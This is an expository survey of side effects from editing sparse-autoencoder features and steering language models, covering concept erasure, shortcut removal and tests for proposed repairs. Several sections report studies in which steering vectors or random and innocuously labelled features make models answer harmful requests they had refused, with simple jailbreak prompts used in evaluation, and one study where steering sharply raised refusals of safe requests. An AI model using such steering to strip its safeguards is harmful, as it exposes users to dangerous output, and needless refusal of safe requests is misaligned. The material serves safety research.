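Editing one latent can disturb another even if each has only one function. The Gemma dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained have about 18,400 directions for activation lists of 2,304 entries, and at most 2,304 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses a linear approximation to describe the consequence. If an edit adds α·v to the activations, and g is the gradient of some later feature (the rate at which it rises as the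 activations change), then

change in the later feature ≈ α · (g · v)

Two random unit vectors with 2,304 entries typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative. If g also has length one, ablating a latent with an activation of 3 would change an unrelated feature by about 0.06, while steering with a strength of 50 would change it by about 1. Some pairs of latents have much more similar directions, so editing one disturbs the other more.

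Ablation should therefore usually disturb other features less than strong steering does, because it can remove only what the latent was contributing.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering can also put a model into an internal state that no text input would produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this almost always happens.

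A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it can process only a finite number of prompts, which produce a finite number of activation lists. The possible lists of real numbers form a continuous space, so if someone shifts one of these activation lists in a random direction, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero.

Mishra and colleagues extended the proof from random directions to the kind researchers commonly steer with, a difference between average activations. They treated the squared distance between the steered list and a natural list as a function of the model's weights. For networks with suitably smooth components, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights with probability zero. They ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is positive. Even a direction designed to match another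 prompt's activations at one token will almost surely fail to match them at the next. Searches for equivalent prompts in three language models also found none.

The theorem is about exact equality, so it would apply even to a shift too small to affect any answer. It shows that prompts can't reach the steered states, but not that those states are harmful. It also doesn't specifically cover directions from a sparse autoencoder, though these seem unlikely to be an exception. Mishra and colleagues instead conclude from it that defeating a model's safeguards by steering doesn't alone show that a user could do the same with a prompt.

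In model repair, how far an edit moves the activations probably matters more than whether a prompt could reproduce them exactly. Training shapes how a model behaves on the activations that text produces, so its behaviour far from them is less assured. In experiments for Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply beyond that range for every feature.

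### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A classifier may rely on several spurious signals, often called shortcuts, and removing one can increase its reliance on the others. Suppose all the nurses' biographies in the ambiguous set came from one website and all the professors' from another, each with its own writing style. Profession, gender and style would all predict the training labels perfectly.

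Suppose gender is three times as large as profession in the activations, and style is twice as large as profession. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours contributions proportional to the squares of these sizes, so profession, gender and style contribute in the ratio 1 : 9 : 4. If the contributions add up to 7, profession contributes 0.5, gender 4.5 and style 2. The table shows how the scores of two nurses change if an engineer ablates gender and then retrains the probe until the contributions again add up to 7. A positive score means "nurse".

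| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Style | Male nurse, nurses' style | Female nurse, professors' style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Gender ablated | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Gender ablated, probe retrained | 1.4 | 0 | 5.6 | 7 | −4.2 |

The edit corrects the answer for the male nurse but makes it wrong for the female nurse, whose gender had been compensating for the misleading style. Retraining then makes the classifier rely on style even more. A test set that balanced gender but not style would make the repair look complete.

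In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that methods that reduced image classifiers' reliance on one shortcut increased their reliance on others. This happened on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset they built with controlled spurious cues. They tested general methods for mitigating shortcuts, not edits to dictionary features, so extending the result to feature editing is an inference. But the reasoning applies to any repair that leaves a shortcut available, especially if the model is then retrained.

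According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), researchers still lacked a theory of when the effect occurs. The paper also notes that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective changes to the data covers only some of them. Ordinary evaluation may not reveal the rest. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that tests for known shortcuts can confirm that a model avoids them, but not that it uses relevant information instead.

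SHIFT's optional retraining step carries this risk. On the biographies, the retrained probes came close to the oracle, so there was probably no other important shortcut available. If the data had a second shortcut, such as writing style, a person reading the whole shortlist might notice the features for it and reject them too. A ranking based on gender labels would give no weight to writing style. This possibility is a better argument for inspecting features than the biography results are.

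### Counting the answers that an edit spoils

Average accuracy can hide how many answers an edit changes. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) therefore counted the answers that became right and those that became wrong. Their method automatically selects the dictionary feature in each layer whose activation while the model is answering has the highest positive correlation with the answer being right. It then steers with each selected feature at a strength equal to that feature's average activation on correct answers. The researchers looked up descriptions of the features only afterwards.

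They define the side effect ratio as

side effect ratio = answers changed for the worse / all changed answers

On MMLU, steering Gemma-2-2B changed 879 answers, correcting 697 and making 182 (21%) wrong. Fine-tuning changed 2,724 answers and made 1,108 (41%) of them wrong. The net gains were almost the same, 515 answers for steering and 508 for fine-tuning, but steering made about a sixth as many correct answers wrong.

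The advantage did not extend to every task. On mathematical word problems, steering with one latent per layer lowered average accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, and results varied greatly between runs. Its side effect ratio was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for fine-tuning. This version, which produced the MMLU result, is therefore an exception to Cho and colleagues' claim that their method had lower ratios on all tasks. Versions with fewer latents had lower ratios than fine-tuning on these problems, at 0.57 and 0.59, but still spoiled more answers than they corrected.

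The ratio also measures damage only on the task the edit was meant to improve. Applying the same edit to other tasks gives a better idea of its side effects. Editing latents chosen for ambiguous questions about social bias raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 53.9%, but lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMLU from 14.0% to 11.0%.

In a separate test, the researchers steered Gemma-2-2B to refuse more harmful requests and varied the strength:

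| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Safe requests refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 | 52.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 | 52.3 |
| 1.0 | 60.4 | 21.9 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 | 51.4 |
| 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 49.9 |

At the strength of 1.0 that Cho and colleagues recommend, the refusal rate rose by 14 percentage points for harmful requests and by 19.5 for safe ones. Much of the effect was therefore a general tendency to refuse, although the researchers describe it as a targeted safety improvement. MMLU accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the problem. At 2.0, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests, which the researchers attribute to a collapse of the model.

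In a control experiment, the researchers steered with randomly chosen latents, using the same number per layer, and MMLU accuracy fell to 6.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers, although the researchers describe the result as comparable to chance. In SHIFT's experiment, ablating random latents changed almost nothing because most of them were already inactive. Amplifying a misunderstood feature can therefore do far more damage than switching it off.

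### Refusals lost to unrelated steering

A developer who steers a model for a harmless purpose may not think to check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Three recent studies measured harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers. Two used contrast-based steering vectors, which come from differences between activations on two kinds of example. The third used random directions and dictionary features.

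Xiong, He and colleagues (*Steering Externalities*, February 2026) built steering vectors from harmless data for two common purposes. One made models more willing to comply with requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, March 2026) tested vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*The Rogue Scalpel*, 2025) tested 1,000 random directions on each of three models and 1,000 dictionary features on one of them.

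| Study | Source of the direction | Model | Harmful compliance before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Contrast between refusing and complying | Llama-3-8B | 2 | 38.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Contrast between prompts with and without a JSON instruction | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 11.5 |
| Li, Fastowski and colleagues | Contrast for self-awareness | Qwen 14B | 4 | 42 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Random, average of 1,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 4.6 |
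| Korznikov and colleagues | Random, average of 1,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 3.8 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Dictionary features, average of 1,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 4.6 |

All these figures are for harmful requests without an added attempt to bypass the model's safeguards. The first three rows are striking individual cases, while the last three are averages over many directions, so the table doesn't show that contrast-based vectors are generally more dangerous. The increase from 4% to 42% was exceptional in its own study, where steering usually changed compliance with these requests by less than 15 percentage points. Some vectors made models refuse harmful requests more often.

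The result for compliance steering is the least surprising, because the vector was meant to suppress refusals, though only of harmless requests. Those refusals fell from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B, but only from 2% to zero in Llama-3-8B, a tiny benefit for such a large loss of safety. JSON steering is a clearer case of a side effect, because producing JSON doesn't require a model to answer harmful requests.

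Xiong and colleagues propose that steering makes a model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, and that the model then tends to continue as it began. In line with this, steering changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens. They also suggest that steering makes the model represent harmful requests more like harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses when w · h is positive, where h is its list of activations and w is a direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering adds αv to h, which changes w · h by α(w · v). If w · h was 1.0 and the change is −1.5, the new value is −0.5 and the model no longer refuses.

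The researchers illustrated this change with a two-dimensional plot of activations, in which 60.8% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. The plot is weak evidence for the explanation because such plots distort distances, and because the two percentages are nearly equal even though compliance steering generally did more harm.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested a similar idea more directly. They estimated a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, and measured how closely each steering vector aligned with it. They then compared this similarity with how much the vector changed compliance with harmful requests that included a simple jailbreak, which is prompt text meant to defeat the model's safeguards. In five of the six models, the similarity explained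 at least 85% of the variation in the effect. Vectors pointing against the refusal direction increased compliance, while those pointing along it reduced it.

However, removing the overlap from a vector solved only a small part of the problem. The corrected vector is

v − (v · r) r

where r has length one, so nothing of the refusal direction remains in it. In the models larger than three billion parameters, this typically reduced the change in compliance by only 15–25%. The researchers suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component they had removed. Either way, checking a vector against one known refusal direction is not enough to make it safe.

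The dictionary features that Korznikov and colleagues found harmful had almost no similarity to a known refusal direction. This is evidence against overlap as a general explanation, and it fits the finding that most of the effect remains when the overlap is removed. Contrast-based vectors for behaviours like sycophancy may happen to point against refusal, while other directions may interfere with the computations that lead to it. Steering Llama-3.1-8B in a random direction did the most harm in the middle layers and much less in later ones, which fits such interference better than it fits cancelling a decision the model had already made.

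Of the 1,000 dictionary features tested, steering with any one of 817 made the model comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests. At the strength used, random steering reduced the model's MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary test of ability could easily have missed the damage.

That strength was still high, since each edit added a vector three-quarters as long as the model's average activation vector at every ordinary token of the prompt and the answer. Ablating a latent that is only sometimes active would usually change the model much less. These experiments are a good reason to test refusals after steering, but they don't show how often a typical ablation would weaken refusals.

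Goyal and Daumé divide such tests by three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that an edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, and it is the only kind that MMLU can provide evidence about. Control specificity means that the edit preserves behaviours related to the target, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce unnecessary refusals. Robustness specificity means that it still preserves those related behaviours when the kind of input changes.

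### Whether labelled features are safer

The most harmful dictionary features in *The Rogue Scalpel* had harmless-sounding labels, such as "providing a list of options", "brand identity" and verbs that express possibility. In one demonstration, amplifying a "Portuguese" feature had its intended effect but also made the model comply with a harmful request it had previously refused.

Anthropic's experiments in 2024 had already shown such side effects. The researchers selected 29 features whose labels concerned social bias or political ideology, and measured both the expected effects and others. Raising the steering factor for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10%. It unexpectedly increased a measure of age bias by even more, 13%, although the feature was not necessarily active in texts about age.

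The political results were similar. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Its label mentioned only abortion, but it also increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Political opinions often go together in the text that models learn from, which may explain the connection.

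Some of the broad effects were welcome. Amplifying features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. Amplifying the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on the bias test, but amplifying the multiple-perspectives feature did not.

These experiments don't show whether human-verified labels would make edits safer, because a language model wrote the labels. Anthropic acknowledged that the labels might be inaccurate and that they described where a feature was active, not what it would do. Even a person who confirmed every label from the same passages could have missed the effects on age bias and immigration, as the difference between input and output scores also shows. Side effects aren't unique to editing features, since changing the prompt affected untargeted topics to a similar degree in a preliminary comparison.

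CorrSteer compares labels with measurements more directly. Cho and colleagues removed the latents whose descriptions concerned formatting, such as semicolons and program code, and kept those about subjects such as medicine or mathematics. This preserved 89% of the improvement on MMLU and made the results vary much less between runs. On ambiguous questions about social bias, it raised accuracy from 62.1%, with the full set of latents chosen for that task, to 63.9%. Accuracy reached 66.0% when the researchers instead discarded latents that did not help on validation data, so measuring the effect worked better there than relying on the descriptions.

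Nobody has yet compared the side effects of editing features that people have checked with those of editing unchecked features that have similar effects on the target. Until someone does, the best argument for a label is that it suggests what else to test. For example, a label about abortion is a reason to test other political questions, even if we can't use the label to predict the result.

### Forecasting side effects before an edit

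An alternative is to predict side effects from numbers that researchers can calculate without editing anything. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, a study from June 2026, does this for four combinations of model and dictionary, with 300 latents in each. It uses four groups of predictors:

- the geometry of the latent, including how close its direction is to others in the dictionary, which the study calls crowding
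- how often and how strongly the latent is active
- which other latents are active at the same time
- how strongly the latent's direction would affect the output vocabulary if the model read it directly

The study steered with each latent at a strength of 1 and recorded two outcomes to predict. Stability is the absolute value of the similarity between the effect on the model's output in one context and the average effect over many contexts. If steering raised only "nurse" in one context and only "ward" by the same amount in another, the average effect would raise both words equally, and stability would be 0.71 out of a possible 1. Collateral is the number of later features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

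A regression on the predictors, excluding activation strength, forecast these quantities better than the latents' activation frequency or strength did. The harder test was to rank new latents by their predicted side effects, then steer with those at the top and bottom of the ranking on fresh text. The table compares the latents predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy | Significant benefit |
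|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Collateral |

The clearest practical gain was in Llama, where the latents predicted to be clean caused about 26% less collateral damage for the same effect. In Gemma, the reduction was only 4%. Each group contained just 25 to 32 latents. In Pythia and Gemma, the groups also differed in how strongly they affected the output, which may explain part of the contrast.

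No single warning sign worked in every model. In GPT-2, crowding was the best predictor of both quantities, as expected if overlapping directions cause side effects. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of collateral was the direct effect on the output vocabulary. In Gemma, the strongest single predictor was the size of the weights that detect the latent, which predicted a version of stability that accounts for the sign of the effect.

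The likely reason is that the dictionaries differ. Directions in the GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries were more crowded on average, while Gemma's dictionary had less crowded directions but many more latents active together. In Llama's dictionary, latents differed most in how strongly they directly affected the output. The study covered only four combinations of model and dictionary, so it can't separate their effects.

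Side effects remained predictable when Llama's dictionary was replaced with one four times as large, but the ranking then helped with stability instead of collateral. An engineer with a new dictionary would therefore have to steer with a sample of its latents, measure the effects, and fit a new regression before ranking the rest.

Even a good forecast of this kind covers only changes in other features and in the predicted next word, not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Refusal may be hard to predict from a small sample of requests, because Korznikov and colleagues found that a feature's ability to break refusal on some requests generalised poorly to others.

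## Repairs that only appear to work, and the tests that expose them

An edit may improve the repair score and have no side effects but still fail to repair the model. The unwanted signal may remain in a form that the score does not detect, or the edit may cancel the signal's effect only on the test data.

### High scores from an untrained dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues computed their TPP score, which measures whether an edit affects one class but not the others, at several stages of autoencoder training. Before training, the autoencoder's directions are random, so no latent can have learned to represent nurses or professors. Yet without the LLM judge, an untrained autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B scored relatively well.

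The researchers believe this happened because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, while the model's activation lists have only 2,304 entries. The trained autoencoders that did best on SCR had between 20 and 100 active latents. Nine thousand is about half of an 18,400-latent dictionary, as expected if each random latent is active on roughly half of all tokens.

They did not test this explanation, but a rough calculation shows how so many active latents could raise the score. Suppose the ranking picks the fifty directions, out of 18,400, that are most similar to the weights of the "nurse" probe. Their average similarity would be only about 0.06, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions. But the parts that point elsewhere mostly cancel when the fifty are added, so their sum would have a similarity of about 0.4. Ablating all fifty could therefore lower the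 nurse probe's accuracy more than the other probes' accuracy, even though none of the fifty represents nurses.

A repair can score well because of how its latents were ranked, even if the autoencoder contributed nothing. Researchers can check for this by applying the same selection rule to an untrained dictionary. If that also scores well, it undermines any claim that the edit isolated a concept, though the edit may still be useful. Editing latents that are active on half of all tokens would probably also disrupt much of the model's other behavior.

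Random directions can also produce visible changes in a chatbot. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model with about four billion parameters, for latents that distinguish its default assistant from the characters it plays. They steered with each latent and had a language model look for a consistent change in the answers. A latent passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of 12 answers under at least two of six conditions.

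As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random directions in each of three layers, scaled to match the sizes of real latents. 72% of the random directions passed in the earliest layer, 60% in the middle one, and 40% in the latest. Passing was therefore weak evidence that a latent had a particular function.

The kind of effect distinguished the selected latents from random directions more clearly. Of the random directions that passed, 69–85% had no consistent effect across most of the conditions, compared with 21–26% of the selected latents. None of these random directions made a character start behaving like the assistant, as some of the latents did. The selected latents had an advantage in this comparison because they had already passed filters based on when they were active.

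The corresponding control for a repair is to edit a random set of the same number of features, active on the same texts, in a way that changes the activations by about the same amount. SHIFT's random control matched only the number of features. Researchers should also test more than one random set. If the choice of features made no difference, the repair would beat all 20 of 20 random sets only one time in 21, or just under 5% of the time.

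### Gender that remains after its removal

Some of the early evidence that removal can be incomplete comes from word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its dot product with the difference between the lists for "he" and "she". One method set this dot product to zero for words that are not inherently gendered. Another trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one entry, which users could discard.

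*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information remained after debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted them into two clusters, using an algorithm that had no access to their gender associations. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

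| Method | Clusters matching gender, before (%) | After (%) | New classifier's accuracy, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the gender component to zero | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.25 | 88.88 |
| Training new embeddings | 100 | 85.6 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

The original measure had missed most of the information that a new classifier could recover. Not all of that information is necessarily harmful, because "nurse" and "caregiver" also have similar meanings, and embeddings without that similarity would be less useful.

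In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found that removing a concept from a model can also damage the features the model needs for its task. They studied methods that train a probe to predict the concept and then remove the direction the probe uses, often repeating this many times. They proved that the probe can give weight to the task's features even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly. This happens when the task's features help separate the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary.

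Suppose one feature is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and another is +1 for women and −1 for men. A gender probe should use only the second feature, but because the two are correlated it learns the direction 0.6·profession + 0.8·gender. Removing that direction changes the features as follows:

| Biography | Profession and gender before | Component along the probe | Profession and gender after |
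|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1, 1 | 1.4 | 0.16, −0.12 |
| Male nurse | 1, −1 | −0.2 | 1.12, −0.84 |
| Female nurse with a stronger gender signal | 1, 2 | 2.2 | −0.32, 0.24 |

A classifier that uses only the profession feature originally gave all three nurses the same score. After the attempt to remove gender, it favours the man and classifies the third nurse as a professor, so the edit has made an unbiased classifier biased.

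To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers did not use it. Removing the concept should have left them unchanged. But in a synthetic task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the concept, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%). In a task about contradictory sentences, with negation words as the concept, accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated. On two collections of tweets, it fell below 60%.

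Stopping the removal early was not safe either. When the two synthetic labels agreed in 80% of examples, the researchers tested the classifier at the point where its accuracy began to drop. Changing the sentence length altered its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

The same check would work for feature editing. An engineer could ablate the selected gender latents from a profession probe trained on balanced biographies. If the probe's accuracy falls, the latents probably also carry information about profession. The check guards against the common mistake of treating a drop in accuracy after removing a concept as proof that the classifier had been using it.

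### What a guarantee of removal covers

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that does not depend on a trained probe. It uses a proof that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. The proof covers probes trained with convex losses, which include the usual ones. To remove gender, the method therefore has to make the averages for men and women equal.

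The edit first subtracts the overall average from the activations and rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part that correlates with gender, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it from the original activations. Among linear edits that make the average activations the same for each gender, this one changes the activations least on average.

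Two groups can have the same average activation and still be distinguishable. Suppose that along some direction every woman has an activation of 0, while half of the men have −1 and the other half have +1. Both averages are zero, which satisfies a guarantee of equal averages, but a probe that measures distance from zero separates men and women perfectly.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about an attribute remains after LEACE in four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the one to remove. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random image with the removed attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the proof requires. On new images, linear probes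 scored between 0.538 and 0.554, but small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

A new probe should therefore resemble whatever will use the edited activations. In SHIFT, only a linear probe used them, so retraining a linear probe was a suitable test. In a chatbot, the later layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe that performs at chance would be weak evidence that the repair worked.

The probe's score also needs the right baseline. If 80% of nurses are women and 80% of professors are men, a probe that detects only profession will still predict gender with 80% accuracy. An engineer should therefore test the probe on balanced data, or separately within each profession.

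Testing within each profession can also reveal a conflict that He and colleagues proved for data in which the task and the unwanted attribute are correlated. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are professors. A score that is 1 for nurses and 0 for professors averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, even if it contains no information about gender beyond what profession reveals. LEACE must equalise these averages. If nurses still score 1 point higher than professors of the same gender, men must score 0.6 points higher than women in the same profession.

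The edited score then differs between men and women with the same job. It also separates the two most common groups, female nurses and male professors, less well, because the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. No linear edit can both equalise the overall averages and remove the differences within each profession, unless it also removes the linear information about profession. Balanced data avoid this conflict because profession and gender are uncorrelated.

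The researchers found the same problem in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted signal was the tube that doctors insert to treat it, which classifiers can use as a shortcut. Among 19,237 X-rays from one hospital, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, down from 0.870. With shuffled labels, noise alone produced scores up to about 0.578.

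LEACE also made the diagnosis harder for linear classifiers, whose overall score fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The score fell from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated collapsed lungs and from about 0.95 to 0.61 for treated ones, so the classifiers went from doing better on patients with tubes to doing worse on them.

A modified version of the method equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. It left a similar amount of information about the tubes (0.767), but the classifiers kept a score of 0.865. This version needs examples of every combination of diagnosis and tube, so it cannot work on the ambiguous biographies, where gender never varies within a profession. Another removal method, which others had proposed for medical images, made the tubes easier to detect within each diagnosis than in the unedited data, raising the neural networks' scores by 0.066 to 0.142.

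### Several features with the same signal

Ablating one feature may have little effect because others carry the same information. Danilov and colleagues report that in a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence by itself, but they offer two plausible reasons. Autoencoders often split one concept into several latents, and a model can recover information removed at one token from another. They assumed two or three latents per concept, a rough estimate based on measurements of other dictionaries.

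Suppose a model answers "nurse" when a score is positive and "professor" when it is negative. The words describing a man's work contribute −0.5 to the score, and three latents for feminine language contribute 1 each, for a total of 2.5. Ablating any one of the three latents lowers the score to 1.5, so the answer stays "nurse". An engineer who counts only changed answers would conclude that none of the latents matters, but ablating all three lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the answer to "professor". Recording the change in the score after each ablation would show each latent's contribution.

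Networks can also compensate for an ablation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues from the same year showing that some later components are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate an earlier one. If an ablation removes 2 points from a score and a backup component restores 1.5, the measured effect is only 0.5.

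Such self-repair can hide a feature's normal role and preserve the behaviour an engineer wants to remove. An attribution score calculated before the edit may not reveal it, since the backup features aren't active yet. Self-repair was impossible in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments because the probe read the edited activations directly. To detect it in a language model with many layers after the edit, researchers would have to ablate the whole set of targeted features, rank the remaining features again, and check whether any became more important.

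Data with the correlation reversed can show whether the known signal still matters, however many features carry it. For the biographies, this means testing only male nurses and female professors. Kumar and colleagues proposed a score that uses such examples:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on conflicting examples / accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples)|

For SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, spuriousness can be calculated using the oracle as the clean classifier. The oracle was right on 94.4% of the conflicting biographies and the original classifier on 35.8%, which gives the original classifier a spuriousness of 0.62. SHIFT reduced this to 0.21, and retraining reduced it to 0.02.

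Examples that reverse the usual pattern should not be the only test, because a classifier that had become biased in the opposite direction could do very well on them. Such a classifier would do worse on ordinary examples, so an engineer needs to test on those too. Most of the effort goes into finding and labelling the reversed examples. With 100 of them, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a test that small can detect a large remaining fault but not a subtle one.

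### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can produce the expected behaviour without changing the feature the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues showed this for subspace patching, in which researchers replace the activation along one direction with its value from another input. If the output changes to match the other input, researchers may conclude that the direction carries the relevant information.

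The researchers' smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Suppose a network copies its input x to its output using three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output as 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third normally passes the input through. Let v be a direction that combines the first two units equally. Patching the component along v from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to work because this is exactly the output for an input of 5, but h₃ still holds the original input of 1.

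Ablation can mislead in the same way. Suppose x is the unwanted signal and an engineer sets the activation along v to zero. For an input of 1, the hidden units become (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output becomes 2·(−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output no longer depends on the input, so the signal seems to be gone. But h₃ still contains it, and the edit has created an opposite signal in h₂ that cancels it in the output.

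The cancellation works only while h₁ and h₃ are equal. If h₁ were 0 on some new data while h₃ was still 1, the ablation would change nothing and the output would return to 1. A new probe trained on the hidden units would detect the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and had to predict "Mary". The researchers used optimisation to find a direction in one layer's neurons that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching all the neurons in the layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%.

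The layer has 3,072 neurons but sends only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers removed the part of their direction that had no effect on this output. If the direction had carried the information normally, the remaining part should have worked about as well, but its effect was only 13.5%. They repeated the test on a direction in the model's main stream of activations, where earlier work had led them to expect the information, and the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average.

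Makelov and colleagues acknowledge an objection to the toy network. Someone could describe the same network with rotated axes, one of which is v. The activation along v is x/√2 and its output weight is √2, so v contributes exactly x to the output. Of the other two axes, one varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the other is always zero. In this description, v is the genuine feature and h₃ is the misleading combination, and nothing in the network's behaviour favours either description.

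They reply that the distinction is less arbitrary in a real model, because the rotation would have to mix different components, such as one layer's neurons and the main stream. They also find it implausible that so many layers would contain two genuine features that always cancel. This seems right for GPT-2, because the analysis of the main stream provides independent evidence. For a repair, it matters less which description is correct than whether the edit still works when the relationship between the units changes.

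Dictionary latents are probably less vulnerable than directions chosen by optimisation, because training an autoencoder does not select directions for their effect on an answer. But picking the latent with the strongest effect from thousands also selects for whatever changes the output, so a successful edit is limited evidence about where the fault was. Makelov and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact it recalls even when those weights do not seem to store the fact.

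### Six tests for a proposed repair

| Test | Explanation that a good result rules out | Cost | What knowing the feature's meaning could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features matched in number, activity and size | Any edit of this size would have helped | One evaluation for each random set | Whether the chosen features have a common theme or merely helped on these data |
| The same selection on an untrained dictionary | The ranking would have worked without learned features | Another selection and evaluation, but no training | Whether a latent represents the concept or a mixture that happens to resemble it |
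| A simple change to the input | The task did not need a feature edit | A rule for changing the text, and usually a retrained classifier | What to change, if nobody has identified the signal |
| Data with the correlation reversed | The classifier still relies on the known signal | Labelled exceptions | Which other signals to vary |
| A newly trained probe | This kind of probe can still recover the signal | Labels for the signal | Whether the probe has found the signal or a legitimate clue that accompanies it |
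| A set of unrelated tasks | The edit caused broad damage | Running and grading each task | Which abilities are most at risk |

The biography experiment failed the test of comparing the feature edit with a simple change to the input, since deleting gendered words did about as well as SHIFT. The feature edit may still have worked, but there was an easier way to get the same result. For signals without a fixed vocabulary, Kumar and colleagues suggest a more flexible version of this change. People write pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted signal, then train the classifier to represent both texts the same way. How well this works depends on how many forms of the signal the pairs cover.

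A set of unrelated tasks is useful only if it includes the behaviour at risk, which a feature's label may suggest.

The tests also differ in how much someone must already know about the fault. Comparing an edit with random features or an untrained dictionary requires only a measure of improvement. Reversing a correlation or training a probe to detect a signal requires someone to have identified the signal first. A classifier could therefore pass all six tests while relying on a second signal nobody had noticed, such as writing style.
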